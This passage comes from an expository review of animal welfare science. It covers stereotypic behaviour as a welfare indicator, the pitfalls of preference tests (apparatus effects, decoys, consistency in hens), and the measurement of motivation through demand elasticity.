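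Four forms of repetitive abnormal behaviour passed all four of the tests that use animals: pacing in carnivores, repetitive running and jumping in rodents, feather-plucking in parrots and self-injury in primates. These behaviours look quite different and occur in distantly related animals, so a single mistaken assumption is less likely to explain all the results.

The review acknowledges a weakness in how its evidence was gathered. It draws on papers that Mason began collecting in 1988 and added to as her projects required, so it covers mink, mice, rhesus monkeys and elephants much better than poultry or fish. Nobody could repeat the search, and unconscious bias may have affected which papers were included and how they were interpreted. The review therefore offers its practical rules as working hypotheses. Its conclusion about housing still seems well supported because many different kinds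 of evidence agree, but some of the finer rules depend on only a few experiments.

The conclusion also concerns moods, not what an animal feels during a bout. Elephants sway and horses weave from side to side when they expect a meal, and hungry sows do more repetitive chewing and chain-manipulation after an unexpected extra meal. People with repetitive behaviours often perform them when they are excited, concentrating or calm. Animals can also be distressed without performing the behaviour. Mink that hear other mink scream tend to hide or freeze, and hens whose food is restricted take several days to start pacing, though they must be hungry well before then. A keeper who recorded each bout as a moment of distress would therefore count some moments that were not distressing and miss others that were.

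### When bad conditions produce no pacing

Animals can be in a bad mood for a long time without developing repetitive abnormal behaviour, so its absence is weak evidence that they are well. Mason and Kitchenham consider such false nulls the indicator's main weakness and identify several causes.

An experiment with Japanese quail illustrates two ways in which measuring repetitive behaviour can miss harm. Some birds lived in barren cages, some were exposed to unpredictable stressors, and some had both. After one week, neither treatment alone had much effect on pacing, but the two together did. This suggests a threshold, below which bad experiences may make an animal more vulnerable without yet changing its behaviour. After two weeks, either treatment alone had increased pacing, and combining them seemed to add nothing, apparently because the birds had reached a ceiling. Measuring pacing only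 in the first week would have missed the harm from each treatment alone, and measuring it only in the second would have missed any extra harm from the combination.

Inactivity is probably the most important reason, in practice, why animals with poor welfare may show no repetitive behaviour. Martin Seligman and his colleagues gave dogs repeated electric shocks they could not escape. The dogs at first cried and struggled, then became quiet and passive, and the reports mention no repetitive behaviour. When construction noise disturbed wild cats in a zoo, they hid more and had higher levels of stress markers, but they paced much less. Pacing alone would have wrongly suggested that their welfare had improved.

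Researchers can partly correct for differences in activity by measuring repetitive behaviour as a share of the time an animal is active. In a study of captive coyotes, the animals performed repetitive behaviour only slightly more often in small pens (8–9% of observations) than in large ones (6–7%). But the coyotes in small pens were also less active overall. As a share of active time, repetitive behaviour took up 17–19% in small pens and 8–10% in large ones. This correction doesn't work when misery has made an animal stop moving almost entirely, so keepers also need to look for hiding, slumped postures and other signs of low mood.

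Some forms of the behaviour also respond to only one kind of problem. Male mink scratch at the partition between cages when they have a male neighbour, and a running wheel reduces their pacing but not this scratching. A keeper who installs wheels and counts only the scratching will miss the drop in pacing.

Cases where the behaviour wrongly suggests poor welfare are less common. Farmed mink with simple toys paced more than those without, apparently because they were more active in general, and the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for activity. Stimulant drugs can make rats repeat movements while probably giving them pleasure. Some behaviour classed as abnormal is not abnormal. Chimpanzees that eat faeces are more likely to have grown up with their mothers and in large groups, and wild chimpanzees do it too. People seem to have classed this as abnormal largely because it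 disgusts them.

### Ranking individuals and species

Mason (1991), in *Stereotypies and Suffering*, had already warned against using the amount of stereotypy to rank animals by how much they suffer. That would work only if differences in motivation explained all the differences in behaviour, but animals also differ in how actively they respond to a bad environment and how readily they form routines. One sow may chew her chain all afternoon while another, equally miserable, lies down.

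Mason and Kitchenham extend the warning to comparisons between families, strains and species. In poor conditions, rhesus monkeys often develop repetitive behaviour, whereas cynomolgus monkeys, a related species, are more likely to sit slumped and inactive. Counting bouts of repetitive behaviour would therefore make the cynomolgus monkeys look happier than the rhesus monkeys.

In 2003 Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason reported that carnivores that range widely in the wild pace more in captivity, and lose more of their young, than those that stay closer to home. Mason and Kitchenham cite later research that supports this pattern and also found that wide-ranging, semi-nomadic carnivores produce fewer young in zoos.

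Pacing alone could not establish that wide-ranging species fare worse, because a species that travels a lot might be more likely to walk when frustrated, where another would hide. The breeding records matter because they do not depend on how a species expresses frustration, although diet or inexperienced mothers could also affect them. Together the two kinds of evidence give zoos good reason to expect more welfare problems with a polar bear than with a carnivore with a small territory. They do not show that a polar bear that paces for two hours a day is worse off than a smaller carnivore that paces for one.

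### Pigs that never develop it and calves that seem calmer

Some pigs tethered in stalls never develop repetitive behaviour, despite obvious distress. In a 1991 study by Willem Schouten and Piet Wiepkema, such pigs at first tried very hard to escape and later had high heart rates. Among similar sows in the same kind of stall, those that chewed and manipulated chains more had lower average heart rates.

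Dairy calves show something similar. Farmers often take them from their mothers early, and many then suck on objects or play repeatedly with their tongues. Those that do this more tend to have lower heart rates, rest more and show more physiological signs of being full.

One explanation is that the behaviour helps the animal cope. Mason and Latham suggest two ways it might do so. The movement may provide some of what the animal is missing, as sucking might for a calf, and they call this "do-it-yourself enrichment". Or the repetition itself may be calming, as repeating a mantra can be for people. People who pull out their own hair may describe the act as a relief, and many autistic people find repetitive movements soothing.

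But the correlation between sucking and a slow heart could also arise because the least upset calves remain active enough to suck on things, while the most upset become withdrawn. Personality might also affect both, since some animals tend to respond to difficulty by acting and others by keeping still. Measurements from the same animal before, during and after a bout are better evidence of coping than comparisons between animals. Some of these measurements do show heart rate falling, as it does in rhesus monkeys after they bite themselves.

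Even if the behaviour helps, it may not fully make up for a bad environment. If it did, animals that perform it should be indifferent between that environment and a better one. Mason and Kitchenham know of one experiment with this result, in which bank voles from barren cages became indifferent between these and more natural ones as their repetitive behaviour developed. Nobody has replicated it, and animals generally avoid housing that promotes the behaviour when they can choose something better. They also tend to show other signs of poor welfare in such housing.

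This argument has a gap, noted in the review itself. Most of the experiments averaged over all the animals in a cage type and did not separate those that perform the behaviour from those that don't. The withdrawn animals might account for most of the ill health while the active ones cope very well, and nobody has yet run the comparison that would test this. Evidence from humans makes this possibility seem unlikely. Few would say that pacing makes imprisonment harmless, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder are still more anxious than other people despite their rituals.

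Repetitive behaviour may well bring calves and sows some relief, but that relief does not justify the stall. A pig that chews its chain and a pig that has given up both need better housing, and the quiet one may need help more urgently.

### Behaviour that outlasts bad housing

Moving an animal to better conditions does not always stop the behaviour, especially if the animal is older or has been doing it for a long time. Mason (1991), in *Stereotypies*, suggested that some stereotypies are relatively independent of present surroundings and reflect a past challenge severe enough to have damaged the nervous system. If so, an animal may keep pacing even though it now feels fine. Repetition may also turn the behaviour into a fixed habit.

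Children adopted from the Romanian orphanages provide some support for the idea that repetitive behaviour may reflect lasting changes in the brain. Some continued to rock or make repetitive hand movements in their new families, particularly those who had spent longest in the institutions, and the children with the most persistent behaviour also had poorer cognitive abilities. But the behaviour declined the longer the children lived with their families, and often disappeared.

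Tilly, Dallaire and Mason (2010), in *Middle-aged mice with enrichment-resistant stereotypic behaviour show reduced motivation for enrichment*, tested whether stereotypic behaviour that persists in better housing is a scar left by earlier conditions or a sign that the better housing has not made the animals feel better. They observed mice aged six to seven months and ten to eleven months, first in barren laboratory cages and then in large, enriched ones. They then measured how much each mouse wanted the enriched cage by making it push through progressively heavier doors to get there.

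The two explanations predict different results. If the behaviour is only a habit or a lasting effect of past conditions, mice that keep doing it in the enriched cage should enjoy that cage as much as other mice do, and push just as hard to reach it. If they keep doing it because they benefit little from the cage, they should push less hard to reach it.

Enrichment reduced the behaviour more in the younger mice. Among the older mice, those whose behaviour fell least were also the least willing to push heavy doors to reach the enrichment. Other results also counted against the habit explanation, since the behaviour did not become more predictable with age and enrichment worked no worse on its more predictable or time-consuming forms. Tilly and colleagues think that age and long-term stress may leave animals warier of new things and less able to enjoy them.

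This is good evidence against assuming that an old mouse that still runs in circles is content. It is less conclusive about why the mouse values enrichment less, because the result is a correlation among older mice, and willingness to push a door may depend on strength or persistence as well as desire. A mouse with damaged brain circuits might also be slow to pursue something it would enjoy, which would make the scar reading partly right.

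Mason, Coleman and McCowan (2026), in *Ethological scars*, scored 240 rhesus macaques at two American research centres on twelve kinds of bad experience, each from 0 to 1, and added up each monkey's scores. Two kinds concerned the monkey's current cage, and ten concerned its past, including early separation from its mother, time alone, aggressive cagemates, research projects and stays in hospital. According to *Abnormal repetitive behaviour and exposure to negative experiences in rhesus monkeys* (2026), which sets out the study's data, the people who scored the monkeys' histories did not know how the monkeys behaved. Cameras then recorded how often each monkey paced, rocked, plucked its hair or did something similar.

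At both centres, monkeys with worse histories performed more of the behaviour, but current conditions clearly mattered at only one. This suggests a third reading, in which the behaviour, like shortened telomeres, reflects the total of an animal's bad experiences, past and present, and is a poor guide to its current mood.

The study cannot fully separate the effects of past experiences from those of current conditions. Its score for current conditions covered only the position of the cage and whether the monkey was alone, so it could easily miss other things that were making a monkey unhappy. All the monkeys lived indoors in metal cages. A neuroscientist quoted in *Repetitive behaviours in research monkeys linked to stress history*, an article from EARA, a European association that supports animal research, thinks this housing was itself probably a significant stressor. Some of the past experiences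 could also be results of the abnormal behaviour rather than causes, since a monkey that injures itself may spend more time in hospital or away from cagemates.

Behaviour can also lag behind a change for the worse. Deer mice and mink raised in good housing and then moved to barren cages still performed less repetitive behaviour than animals that had always lived in barren ones, though the move had probably left them feeling worse. Latham and Mason note that in other cases animals that lose enriched housing become even more stereotypic than those that never had it. A zoo that takes in an adult animal therefore needs to know the animal's history to interpret its pacing. If the pacing persists after the zoo has improved the enclosure, the zoo should check the animal's health and whether it uses and wants what the new enclosure offers before concluding that the pacing is only a habit.

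### Whether stopping the behaviour helps

Many horse owners consider crib-biting an unsightly vice and try to prevent it. A horse that crib-bites grips a fixed object with its front teeth, leans back and tenses its neck, sometimes grunting as air enters its gullet. Owners may fit a crib-strap, which is made of leather and two pieces of hinged metal. They may also put bars on the stable door to prevent weaving, in which a horse swings its head and neck from side to side.

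McBride and Cuddeford (2001), in *The Putative Welfare-Reducing Effects of Preventing Equine Stereotypic Behaviour*, tested a strap to prevent crib-biting and bars to prevent weaving on British army horses. They observed four crib-biters, three weavers and four horses that did neither, each for eleven hours under each treatment. The strap cut crib-biting from about 80 bites an hour to 3. The bars did not significantly reduce weaving, because horses could step back from the door and weave inside the stable.

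The strap was a success by the owner's standard, but the average level of the stress hormone cortisol in the crib-biters' blood rose by over 40% while they wore it. The strap itself was apparently stressful, because cortisol also rose in the control horses, from about 18 to 34 nanograms per millilitre, and they had no crib-biting to prevent. This counts against the conclusion that the crib-biters needed to crib-bite and suffered when they couldn't. McBride and Cuddeford also cite an earlier experiment that stopped horses crib-biting by taking away the surfaces they used and found no effect on cortisol.

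Other results from the same horses suggest that the behaviour helps them. In five horses, cortisol rose before a bout of crib-biting or weaving and was more than a third lower forty minutes after the bout began. This is consistent with relief, but cortisol might have fallen from its peak anyway, and the study did not compare these peaks with similar ones that were not followed by a bout. The sample was also very small. One of the four crib-biters never crib-bit during the trial, and another accounted for most of the bites. The experiment gives reason to doubt that straps are harmless, but it does not show whether horses need to crib-bite.

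Even a painless device would leave the cause in place and remove a sign that might have led someone to look for it. Mason and Latham advise keepers to reduce stereotypies only by tackling the motivation behind them, and the British Veterinary Association's position statement *Abnormal behaviour* describes such behaviour as a possible symptom of unmet welfare needs. Mason, Clubb and colleagues (2007), in *Why and how should we use environmental enrichment to tackle stereotypic behavior?*, call for "zero tolerance" of the behaviour in zoos. The title indicates that they have changes to the animals' surroundings in mind, and their call is compatible with the advice against suppression if zero tolerance means looking for the cause in every case. An animal that is seriously injuring itself is a partial exception, because stopping the injury does some good whatever the cause. But a monkey prevented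 from biting its arm may be as distressed as before.

Stomach trouble is one possible cause of crib-biting. Horses that still crib-bit in the strap did so mostly in the half hour after a meal, and other studies have linked such behaviour in horses with stomach ulcers. Vets also found that 15 of 19 dogs that constantly licked floors and other surfaces had a disorder of the stomach or gut. They treated 17 of the dogs with a special diet and medicine for acid and nausea, and the licking decreased or stopped in 10 of them.

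## What animals choose in preference tests

Repetitive behaviour can show that something is wrong with an animal's housing, but often not how to fix it. Preference tests are a more direct way to find out. An experimenter offers an animal two or more options and records which it chooses or where it spends its time.

The first such test to address a dispute about farm animals concerned the floors of hens' cages. The Brambell committee had objected to "chicken wire", a fine netting with hexagonal holes, because it thought hens' feet were poorly suited to gripping it, and had recommended a heavier rectangular mesh. Fraser and Matthews (1997), in *Preference and Motivation Testing*, describe how Hughes and Black tested this view in 1973. They compared floor materials in pairs, putting one in each half of a cage and recording how long hens spent on each. The hens had no strong preferences, but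 overall they favoured the chicken wire.

The committee's reasoning about feet had sounded sensible, but the hens' choices didn't support it. This doesn't show that chicken wire is a good floor, because the hens could choose only among the floors that Hughes and Black gave them. In *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage*, Dawkins (1978) found that hens preferred a small cage with a grass floor to a larger one with a wire floor. In *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens*, Dawkins (1981) reported that they would even enter cages in which they could hardly turn round to reach litter. Hens can therefore care a great deal about flooring in general, even if they care little which kind of wire they stand on.

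The idea of letting animals choose also came from the committee. One of its members, the ethologist W. H. Thorpe, described African buffalo captured in Kenya in 1964, kept in pens and then released in Nairobi National Park. At nightfall the buffalo went back towards the buildings and tried to get into the paddocks, and one tried to walk through the French windows of the parks director's office. Thorpe concluded that one could legitimately "ask" these animals which life they preferred, because they had experienced both. But the park was new to them and smelled of lions, so they may have been avoiding an unfamiliar place rather than showing a preference for captivity.

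### Cages, pens and outdoor runs

In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, Dawkins (1977) used hens' choices to investigate that question. In one experiment, hens could move freely between battery cages and a pen for twelve hours, and they showed no preference. Dawkins called this "really rather surprising" and suggested that the hens may not have seen much difference between the two. Both were indoors, and the pen differed mainly in being larger and having wood shavings on the floor.

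Dawkins then used a T-maze, a corridor that divides in two. Depending on which way she turned, a hen spent the next five minutes in a battery cage or an outdoor run. This time the hens tended to choose the run.

The run was a different option from the pen, so the two results don't contradict each other, and they can't show how much of the difference came from the procedure. But the procedures do measure different things. A hen with free access can scratch in the shavings for a while, return to the cage, and then leave it again. In the T-maze, each choice commits her for five minutes. Christine Nicol noted in 1986 that hens with a choice of several cage sizes always spend some time in the ones they like less, perhaps to monitor them. Time spent can be a poor measure of preference in any case, since people spend longer in bed than at the table without preferring sleep to food.

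The hens' previous housing also affected their choices. Hens from battery cages at first tended to choose the cage over the run, but a few minutes in the run were enough to change that. Hens that had been living outdoors consistently preferred the run by a wide margin. An experimenter who tested only caged hens and stopped after the first few trials would have concluded that hens prefer the cage.

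A preference for the familiar can take longer to fade. In *Sow Preference for Types of Flooring in Farrowing Crates*, Phillips, Fraser and Thompson (1996) moved nine sows from a room with a concrete floor to an apparatus with three farrowing crates, the narrow stalls in which many sows give birth. One crate was floored with concrete, one with plastic-coated rods and one with metal rods. Before giving birth, the sows strongly preferred to rest on concrete. By the second week after birth, most still did, but the preference had weakened and was no longer statistically significant.

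To find out whether the sows had simply got used to the other floors, Phillips and colleagues kept each of 18 more sows on one of the three floors for a week before testing them. That week changed which floor the sows appeared to prefer in the test. Five of the six kept on concrete chose concrete, and four of the six kept on metal used the metal floor most in the days before farrowing.

A sow reluctant to lie on an unfamiliar floor may need practice before she can lie down and get up on it easily, so her first reaction shouldn't be treated as a lasting preference. Some animals are attracted to novelty for a while, and their early choices are likely to overstate their lasting preference for a new option.

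### How the apparatus can decide the result

Two experiments gave opposite answers about how wide a farrowing stall should be. In 1991 Baxter placed four solid partitions in the middle of a large room to form three open-ended stalls, 55, 95 and 135 centimetres wide. In *Spatial Preferences of farrowing sows*, Petchey (1991) describes a trial with the same spacings and explains that they roughly match a sow's width, height and length. Baxter's sows used the narrowest stall more often than the wider ones, and Baxter concluded that sows prefer small farrowing sites.

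In *Sow preference for farrowing-crate width*, Phillips, Fraser and Thompson (1992) gave 12 sows a choice of three crates, 45, 75 and 120 centimetres wide, arranged like spokes around a central hub. Before, during and after farrowing, the sows preferred the widest crate, the only one in which they could turn round.

Fraser and Matthews suggest two explanations. Baxter's stalls had solid walls, so a narrower stall was also more enclosed. Sows could also walk straight through Baxter's stalls, whereas in the other experiment they had to back out unless the stall was wide enough to turn around in. Width therefore affected the sows differently in the two experiments.

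Some separate evidence supports the first explanation. In *Preference by sows for a partially enclosed farrowing crate* (Phillips, Fraser and Thompson, 1991), younger sows preferred crates with solid sides, while older sows that had farrowed several times in open crates had no clear preference. Petchey also mentions earlier work in which sows preferred to nest in a cubicle rather than in a corner or against an open wall. Baxter's sows may have wanted cover, which they could get only by squeezing into a narrow stall, and the other sows may have wanted to turn round. A wide pen closed on three sides might satisfy both, but neither experiment seems to have offered one.

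A single preference test can mislead someone designing a pig barn, because the result may depend on the equipment used. To check for this, Fraser and Matthews recommend "constructive replication", in which researchers repeat the main features of an experiment with a somewhat different method.

An animal may also be choosing a place, regardless of what the experimenter has put there. In *Dichotomy in choice of nest characteristics by caged laying hens*, researchers gave hens nests with different floors and swapped the nests' positions three times. Some hens kept laying in the same spot and others followed the type of floor, a difference the researchers could not have seen before the swaps.

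A hen's use of a perch doesn't show whether she wants to wrap her feet around it or to be off the ground, because a perch lets her do both. Researchers can separate such features by making animals choose between them. Nicol (2023), in *The Gordon Memorial Lecture*, describes an experiment by Schrader and Muller that offered hens high grids, which they couldn't wrap their feet around, and low perches, which they could. The hens chose the high grids. Researchers can also vary one feature at a time. When they did this with loading ramps, pigs had clear preferences about slope and grip but seemed indifferent to the other features. Results like these are more useful than a ranking of particular products, because farmers can apply them to untested designs.

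### Pigs and straw

In 1985, David Fraser tested whether pigs prefer straw to bare concrete and got very inconsistent results. Later work showed that their preference depends on what they are doing. Pigs are strongly attracted to straw for foraging, but hardly care about it while they are eating from a feeder or drinking. When resting, they prefer it in a cool room and avoid it in a warm one.

Arey (1993), in *The Effect of Bedding on the Behaviour and Welfare of Pigs*, reports that active pigs spend more time in the bedded part of a pen, but that above 25°C resting pigs choose the bare part. Arey argues that this doesn't make bedding unimportant, because the pigs are close to the highest temperature they can comfortably bear and a bare floor is cooler.

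Pigs spend most of the day resting, so a measure of total time mostly records where they rest. Sows in the flooring experiment rested for about 85% of the time. Suppose a sow in a warm room does all of that resting on bare concrete and spends the remaining 15% of her time rooting in straw. She will be on concrete for nearly six times as long as she is in straw, and a test that recorded only total time would suggest that she dislikes the straw. If the farmer then took it away, she would have nothing to root in. Resting time is a sensible measure for comparing floors to lie on, but a bad one for a material that pigs mainly want when they are active.

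A sow's preferences also change around the time she gives birth. Her interest in straw rises sharply just beforehand, when sows normally build nests, and Arey reports that sows kept indoors will pull an average of 23 kilograms of it from a dispenser. An experiment that ended a week earlier would miss this change. In the second trial of the flooring experiment, six of the 18 sows preferred metal before giving birth, and all six moved to another floor within three days of the start of labor. Phillips and colleagues think the metal felt cold against the udder, which becomes warmer and swollen just before birth.

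In an experiment by Phillips, Fraser and Pawluczuk, sows most often chose a floor heated to 35°C for the first three days after farrowing began and had no clear preference over the next three days. In the second week they most often chose the coolest floor, at 22°C. A warm floor suits newborn piglets, so the sow's changing preference would help her choose a good nest site in the wild.

The floor a sow prefers, then, varies. *What do animals want* points out that researchers have known from the start that preferences change with the time of day, age and season, which makes it hard to infer from them what a whole species needs. Many experimenters have therefore replaced brief T-maze trials with recordings that last days or weeks. One group recorded gerbils for 48 hours at a time and found that they clearly preferred dim light for sleeping, but not at other times.

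### How a third option can change the choice

Adding a third option can also change how an animal chooses between the first two, even if it seldom takes the third. Most preference tests assume that this doesn't happen. Under that assumption, a hen that chooses B twice as often as A should still do so after the experimenter adds C. If she then chooses C 10% of the time, she should choose B 60% of the time and A 30%.

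Bateson (2004) shows how this assumption can fail in *Mechanisms of decision-making and the interpretation of choice tests*. Suppose the options are kinds of bedding that differ in comfort and edibility. A scores 40 for comfort and 20 for edibility, and B scores 20 for comfort and 40 for edibility. The experimenter then adds C, which scores 30 for comfort and 10 for edibility.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
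| Comfort | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Edibility | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Total score | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Sum of ranks, A and B only | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | |
| Sum of ranks, all three | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

An animal that adds up the scores will value A and B equally at 60, and introducing C, at 40, makes no difference. But an animal might instead rank the options on each quality and choose the one with the lowest sum of ranks. With only A and B on offer, each ranks first on one quality and second on the other, so they tie at 3. C's comfort score of 30 falls between A's 40 and B's 20, so introducing C pushes B from second to third for comfort. C ranks last for edibility, so A and B keep their ranks there. A's sum is still 3 but B's is now 4, so the animal chooses A, although neither A nor B has changed.

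C is called a decoy. It helps A because it is worse than A in both respects but worse than B in only one. An experimenter could just as easily make B win by giving C scores of 10 for comfort and 30 for edibility. A would then fall from second to third for edibility, and B would win with the lower rank total, 3 to A's 4. An experimenter's choice of decoy can therefore determine which of the other options wins, even if the experimenter doesn't intend it and nobody notices.

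Bateson argues that natural selection might favour choosing by ranking, because comparing options on one quality at a time is easier than combining all their qualities into a single value, and the two methods usually give similar results. People's choices are also influenced by which other options are available. In one study, researchers increased sales of an expensive brand of baked beans by also stocking small cans of the same brand at a proportionately higher price.

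Bateson summarises seven comparisons of animals' choices with two and three options, in honeybees, starlings, gray jays and rufous hummingbirds. In all seven, adding a third option changed preferences between the original two. In three of them, one in jays and two in hummingbirds, an option's share of all choices rose when the third was added, which can't happen if animals give each option a fixed value. The order of preference reversed in both of those hummingbird experiments.

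The weaker effects could also have causes other than ranking. Suppose that an animal takes its favourite on 60% of trials and on the other 40% takes whichever option the experimenter has randomly placed on the left. With two options, the favourite gets 80% of choices and the other gets 20%, a ratio of 4 to 1. With three, the favourite gets about 73% and each of the others about 13%, a ratio of 5.5 to 1. Adding the third option makes the preference look stronger even though it has not changed.

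An option's real value can also depend on what else is available. In an experiment with seven resources, captive mink valued a pool of water much more than toys. Bateson points out that toys might matter more to mink with no pool, because they would then be the only thing to play with. The mink also valued a raised platform more than toys, but they tended to use it for drying off after a swim and might have wanted it less without the pool. A farmer who read the results as a list of priorities, and could afford only the platform, might buy something of little use to the mink.

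All the animal evidence that Bateson reviews comes from foraging, mostly for small amounts of nectar or food, so decoys may not have as much influence on where a sow gives birth. But the problem applies generally to tests in which someone else picks the options, because the result shows only how an animal chooses from that set. Bateson recommends repeating such tests with different sets of options before using them to advise farmers. If animals prefer A to B whichever other options are present, that preference is much more likely to hold on a farm.

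### Whether hens choose consistently

In *Consistency, transitivity and inter-relationships between measures of choice in environmental preference tests*, Browne, Caplen and colleagues (2010) investigated whether hens have settled preferences at all, given how much their choices depend on circumstances. They studied 56 hens over 40 weeks. Each hen lived in three environments with different resources for foraging, perching and nesting. After experiencing a pair of them, she chose between the two six times in a T-maze.

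Nicol, who took part in the research, reports that hens were likely to pick the same environment at least five times out of six, and often picked it all six times. A hen choosing at random would pick the same one at least five times only about 22% of the time. The most consistent hens also chose fastest, as one would expect if they knew what they wanted.

The researchers also checked whether the choices were transitive, meaning that a hen that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Transitive choices suggest that a hen judges all three by the same standard. Browne and colleagues found "some evidence" that hens chose transitively more often than chance would predict, and Nicol later stated the result more firmly. Leaving ties aside, three comparisons can come out in eight ways, and only two are circular, so a hen choosing at random would seem transitive three times out of four.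 This makes it hard to show that hens choose transitively more often than chance.

This is good evidence that hens don't choose at random, and Nicol considers their preferences reliable enough to serve as a benchmark for other indicators. But it only partly answers Bateson, because the hens always chose between two environments, without a decoy. A hen could be consistent about pairs but choose differently when she had a third option.

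The hens also differed in which environment they preferred. If half a flock always chose A and the other half always chose B, averaging their choices would make the flock look indifferent even though every hen had a consistent preference. Faure (1994), in *Choice tests for space in groups of laying hens*, suggests that some hens may prefer a small cage to a larger one, at least when both are bare. Where preferences differ, a farmer may do better to provide both options than to give every hen the one chosen more often.

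### From what an animal chooses to what is good for it

Suppose that an experimenter has avoided all these problems and knows that an animal prefers one option to another. Nicol, Caplen and colleagues, in *Associations between welfare indicators and environmental choice in laying hens*, state the assumption that usually comes next, which is that even domestic animals in artificial surroundings can take everything relevant into account and choose in their own best interests. This combines four claims:

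1. The animal can detect the differences between the options that affect its welfare.
2. It can learn which option has which effects.
3. It gives enough weight to effects that come later.
4. What it wants is still a good guide to what benefits it, even though people have changed its surroundings and perhaps its breed.

Preference tests can miss harms that animals don't detect. Fraser and Matthews report that many species of fish swim away from water polluted with copper, but that fish generally fail to avoid phenol, an industrial chemical, even at concentrations that injure or kill them. Presumably they never evolved a way to detect it. In a preference test, these fish would spend about as much time in the poisoned water as in clean water, and an experimenter who trusted the result would conclude that phenol doesn't matter to them.

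Rats can fail at the second step. They quickly learn to avoid a food that makes them ill if they can recognise it by flavour, but they don't readily learn to do so if only the colour or size of the pellets sets it apart. They can presumably see the difference but don't connect it with the illness. This makes sense for an animal whose ancestors could judge food better by taste than by appearance, but a laboratory rat may go on choosing the pellets that are making it sick.

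Some poultry keepers use trap-nests, which close behind a hen and hold her until someone lets her out. She may spend several hours after laying without food, water or company, yet hens keep going back to these nests. Ian Duncan argued in 1978 that this doesn't prove they don't mind being confined, or even that they want a nest more than they dislike the confinement. A hen about to lay has a strong urge to enter a nest, and she may act on it without any thought of the hours that follow.

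Duncan cited evidence that animals prefer an immediate reward to an equal or larger one later. That was too sweeping, at least for hens. In an experiment Nicol describes, hens could peck one key for three seconds of food after a two-second delay, or another for 22 seconds of food after a six-second delay, and they generally waited for the larger reward. But waiting four more seconds for food is much easier than foreseeing an afternoon without any, so it is still plausible that hens enter a trap-nest because they don't foresee being shut in, as Duncan thought. Their choice doesn't prove this, because a hen that remembered being shut in might still enter if she had nowhere else suitable to lay.

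Domesticated breeds cast doubt on the fourth claim. In the wild, animals that wanted harmful things tended to leave fewer offspring, so wants and needs roughly matched. Bateson notes that selective breeding may have eroded the ability to make good choices, since breeders choose parents for their own reasons. A breed selected for rapid growth, for instance, might want to eat more than its legs and heart can bear. Captivity can cause the same mismatch in animals that were never selectively bred, because choices that would have helped them in the wild may harm them in a cage.

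Bateson mentions Nicol's 1997 reply that giving an animal what it wants may still be best for its welfare, even if the choice is bad for it in the long run, provided that its health doesn't suffer badly. The reply is reasonable if welfare depends on feelings, and it deals with many small conflicts between wants and health. It doesn't help with the fish or the rats, whose health suffers very badly. It also seems not to cover the trap-nest, where the hen stays healthy but what she wants on entering conflicts with what she wants two hours later. An experimenter who records only the moment of entry misses the later want.

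Even if all four claims are true, they show only that the chosen option is better for the animal than the others on offer. It may still be bad, as either option would be for a hen choosing between two bare cages. A simple choice also doesn't show how much better the chosen option is.

Fraser and Matthews suggest offering animals kinds of choices that their species probably evolved to make and that the individuals are used to making. A sow choosing where to give birth is a good candidate, because wild sows choose nest sites too. The advice is harder to follow for many of the questions that farmers and regulators need to answer, such as which of two gauges of wire hens prefer. Hens did not evolve to make that choice, and a hen that has spent her life in a cage has had little practice at choosing anything.

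## How much effort animals will make for what they want

A choice test doesn't show how much an animal minds getting its second choice. Fraser and Matthews give the example that someone who prefers grapes to cherries won't suffer on a diet of cherries, but someone who prefers a house to a dungeon may well suffer in the dungeon. Even a statistically significant preference may be slight, because preference experiments usually offer the options to the same animal, at the same time and in nearly the same place, which removes most random variation.

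The simplest way to test whether an animal cares about what it chose is to see whether it will work for it. In *Operant animal welfare* (2008), a review of such experiments, Patterson-Kane, Pittman and Pajor report that hens work for perches and nest boxes, rats for nest boxes and pigs for straw. Fully feathered hens kept at –5°C would not peck a key for heat, but hens without their insulating feathers would. An animal that can do the task but doesn't presumably cares little about the reward. Animals may also work for things they care about only a little, so researchers need a way to measure how much they care.

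### Dust-bathing measured against hunger

In 1983 Dawkins proposed measuring a poorly understood want against a familiar one, such as hunger. She trained hens to choose between a cage with litter but no food and a cage with food but no litter, then tested them after zero, three and twelve hours without food. According to Fraser and Matthews, the hens' motivation to dust-bathe was about as strong as their motivation to eat after three hours without food.

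The effort hens made to dust-bathe seems modest compared with a 1987 study, cited by Patterson-Kane and colleagues, in which hens worked as hard for a nest box as for food after 20 hours without eating. But the two figures come from different procedures, and how much a hen wants to dust-bathe may depend on when she last did it.

Dawkins also limited the hens' access to food and litter to two, four or eight hours a day, during which they could move between a cage with food and water and one with only litter. They spent a good deal of time in the litter when they had eight hours, but gave up some of that time to eat when they had only two. Neither experiment suggested that hens treat litter as a necessity, though Dawkins regarded the results as preliminary.

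By contrast, Matthews, Temple and Foster later reported in *Quantifying the environmental requirements of layer hens by behavioural demand functions* (1994) that hens worked as readily for peat litter as for food. Patterson-Kane and colleagues found across several studies that hens tend to work hard for litter only if they can see it while they work, which is one possible reason for the difference.

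### Price elasticity of demand

Dawkins took the idea of a necessity from economics. People keep buying about as much bread when its price rises, but they buy fewer luxuries when those become more expensive. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought divided by the percentage change in price. In animal experiments, work such as pressing a lever takes the place of price.

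Suppose a pig has to press a lever 20 times for each reward, and the experimenter raises that number by 10%, to 22.

| Invented numbers | Rewards at 20 presses | Rewards at 22 presses | Change in rewards | Elasticity | Total presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 100 | 98 | –2% | –0.2 | 2,000, rising to 2,156 |
| Toy | 100 | 85 | –15% | –1.5 | 2,000, falling to 1,870 |

Demand is inelastic if the elasticity lies between 0 and –1, as it does for food here. The pig then does more work in total when each reward requires more work. Demand for the toy is elastic, so the pig does less work in total when the requirement rises. For larger changes in the requirement, researchers plot the logarithm of the number of rewards against the logarithm of the work required per reward and take the slope as the elasticity, often leaving out the minus sign. If these slopes stayed the same, doubling the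 original work requirement would cut the food rewards from 100 to 87 and the toy rewards to 35.

Dawkins (1990), in *From an animal's point of view*, argued that how hard an animal will work to reach or escape a situation indicates how it feels about that situation. On this view, withholding something is "very likely to cause suffering" if the animal's demand for it is inelastic, meaning that the animal keeps working for it even as the effort required rises, so keepers should provide such things first.

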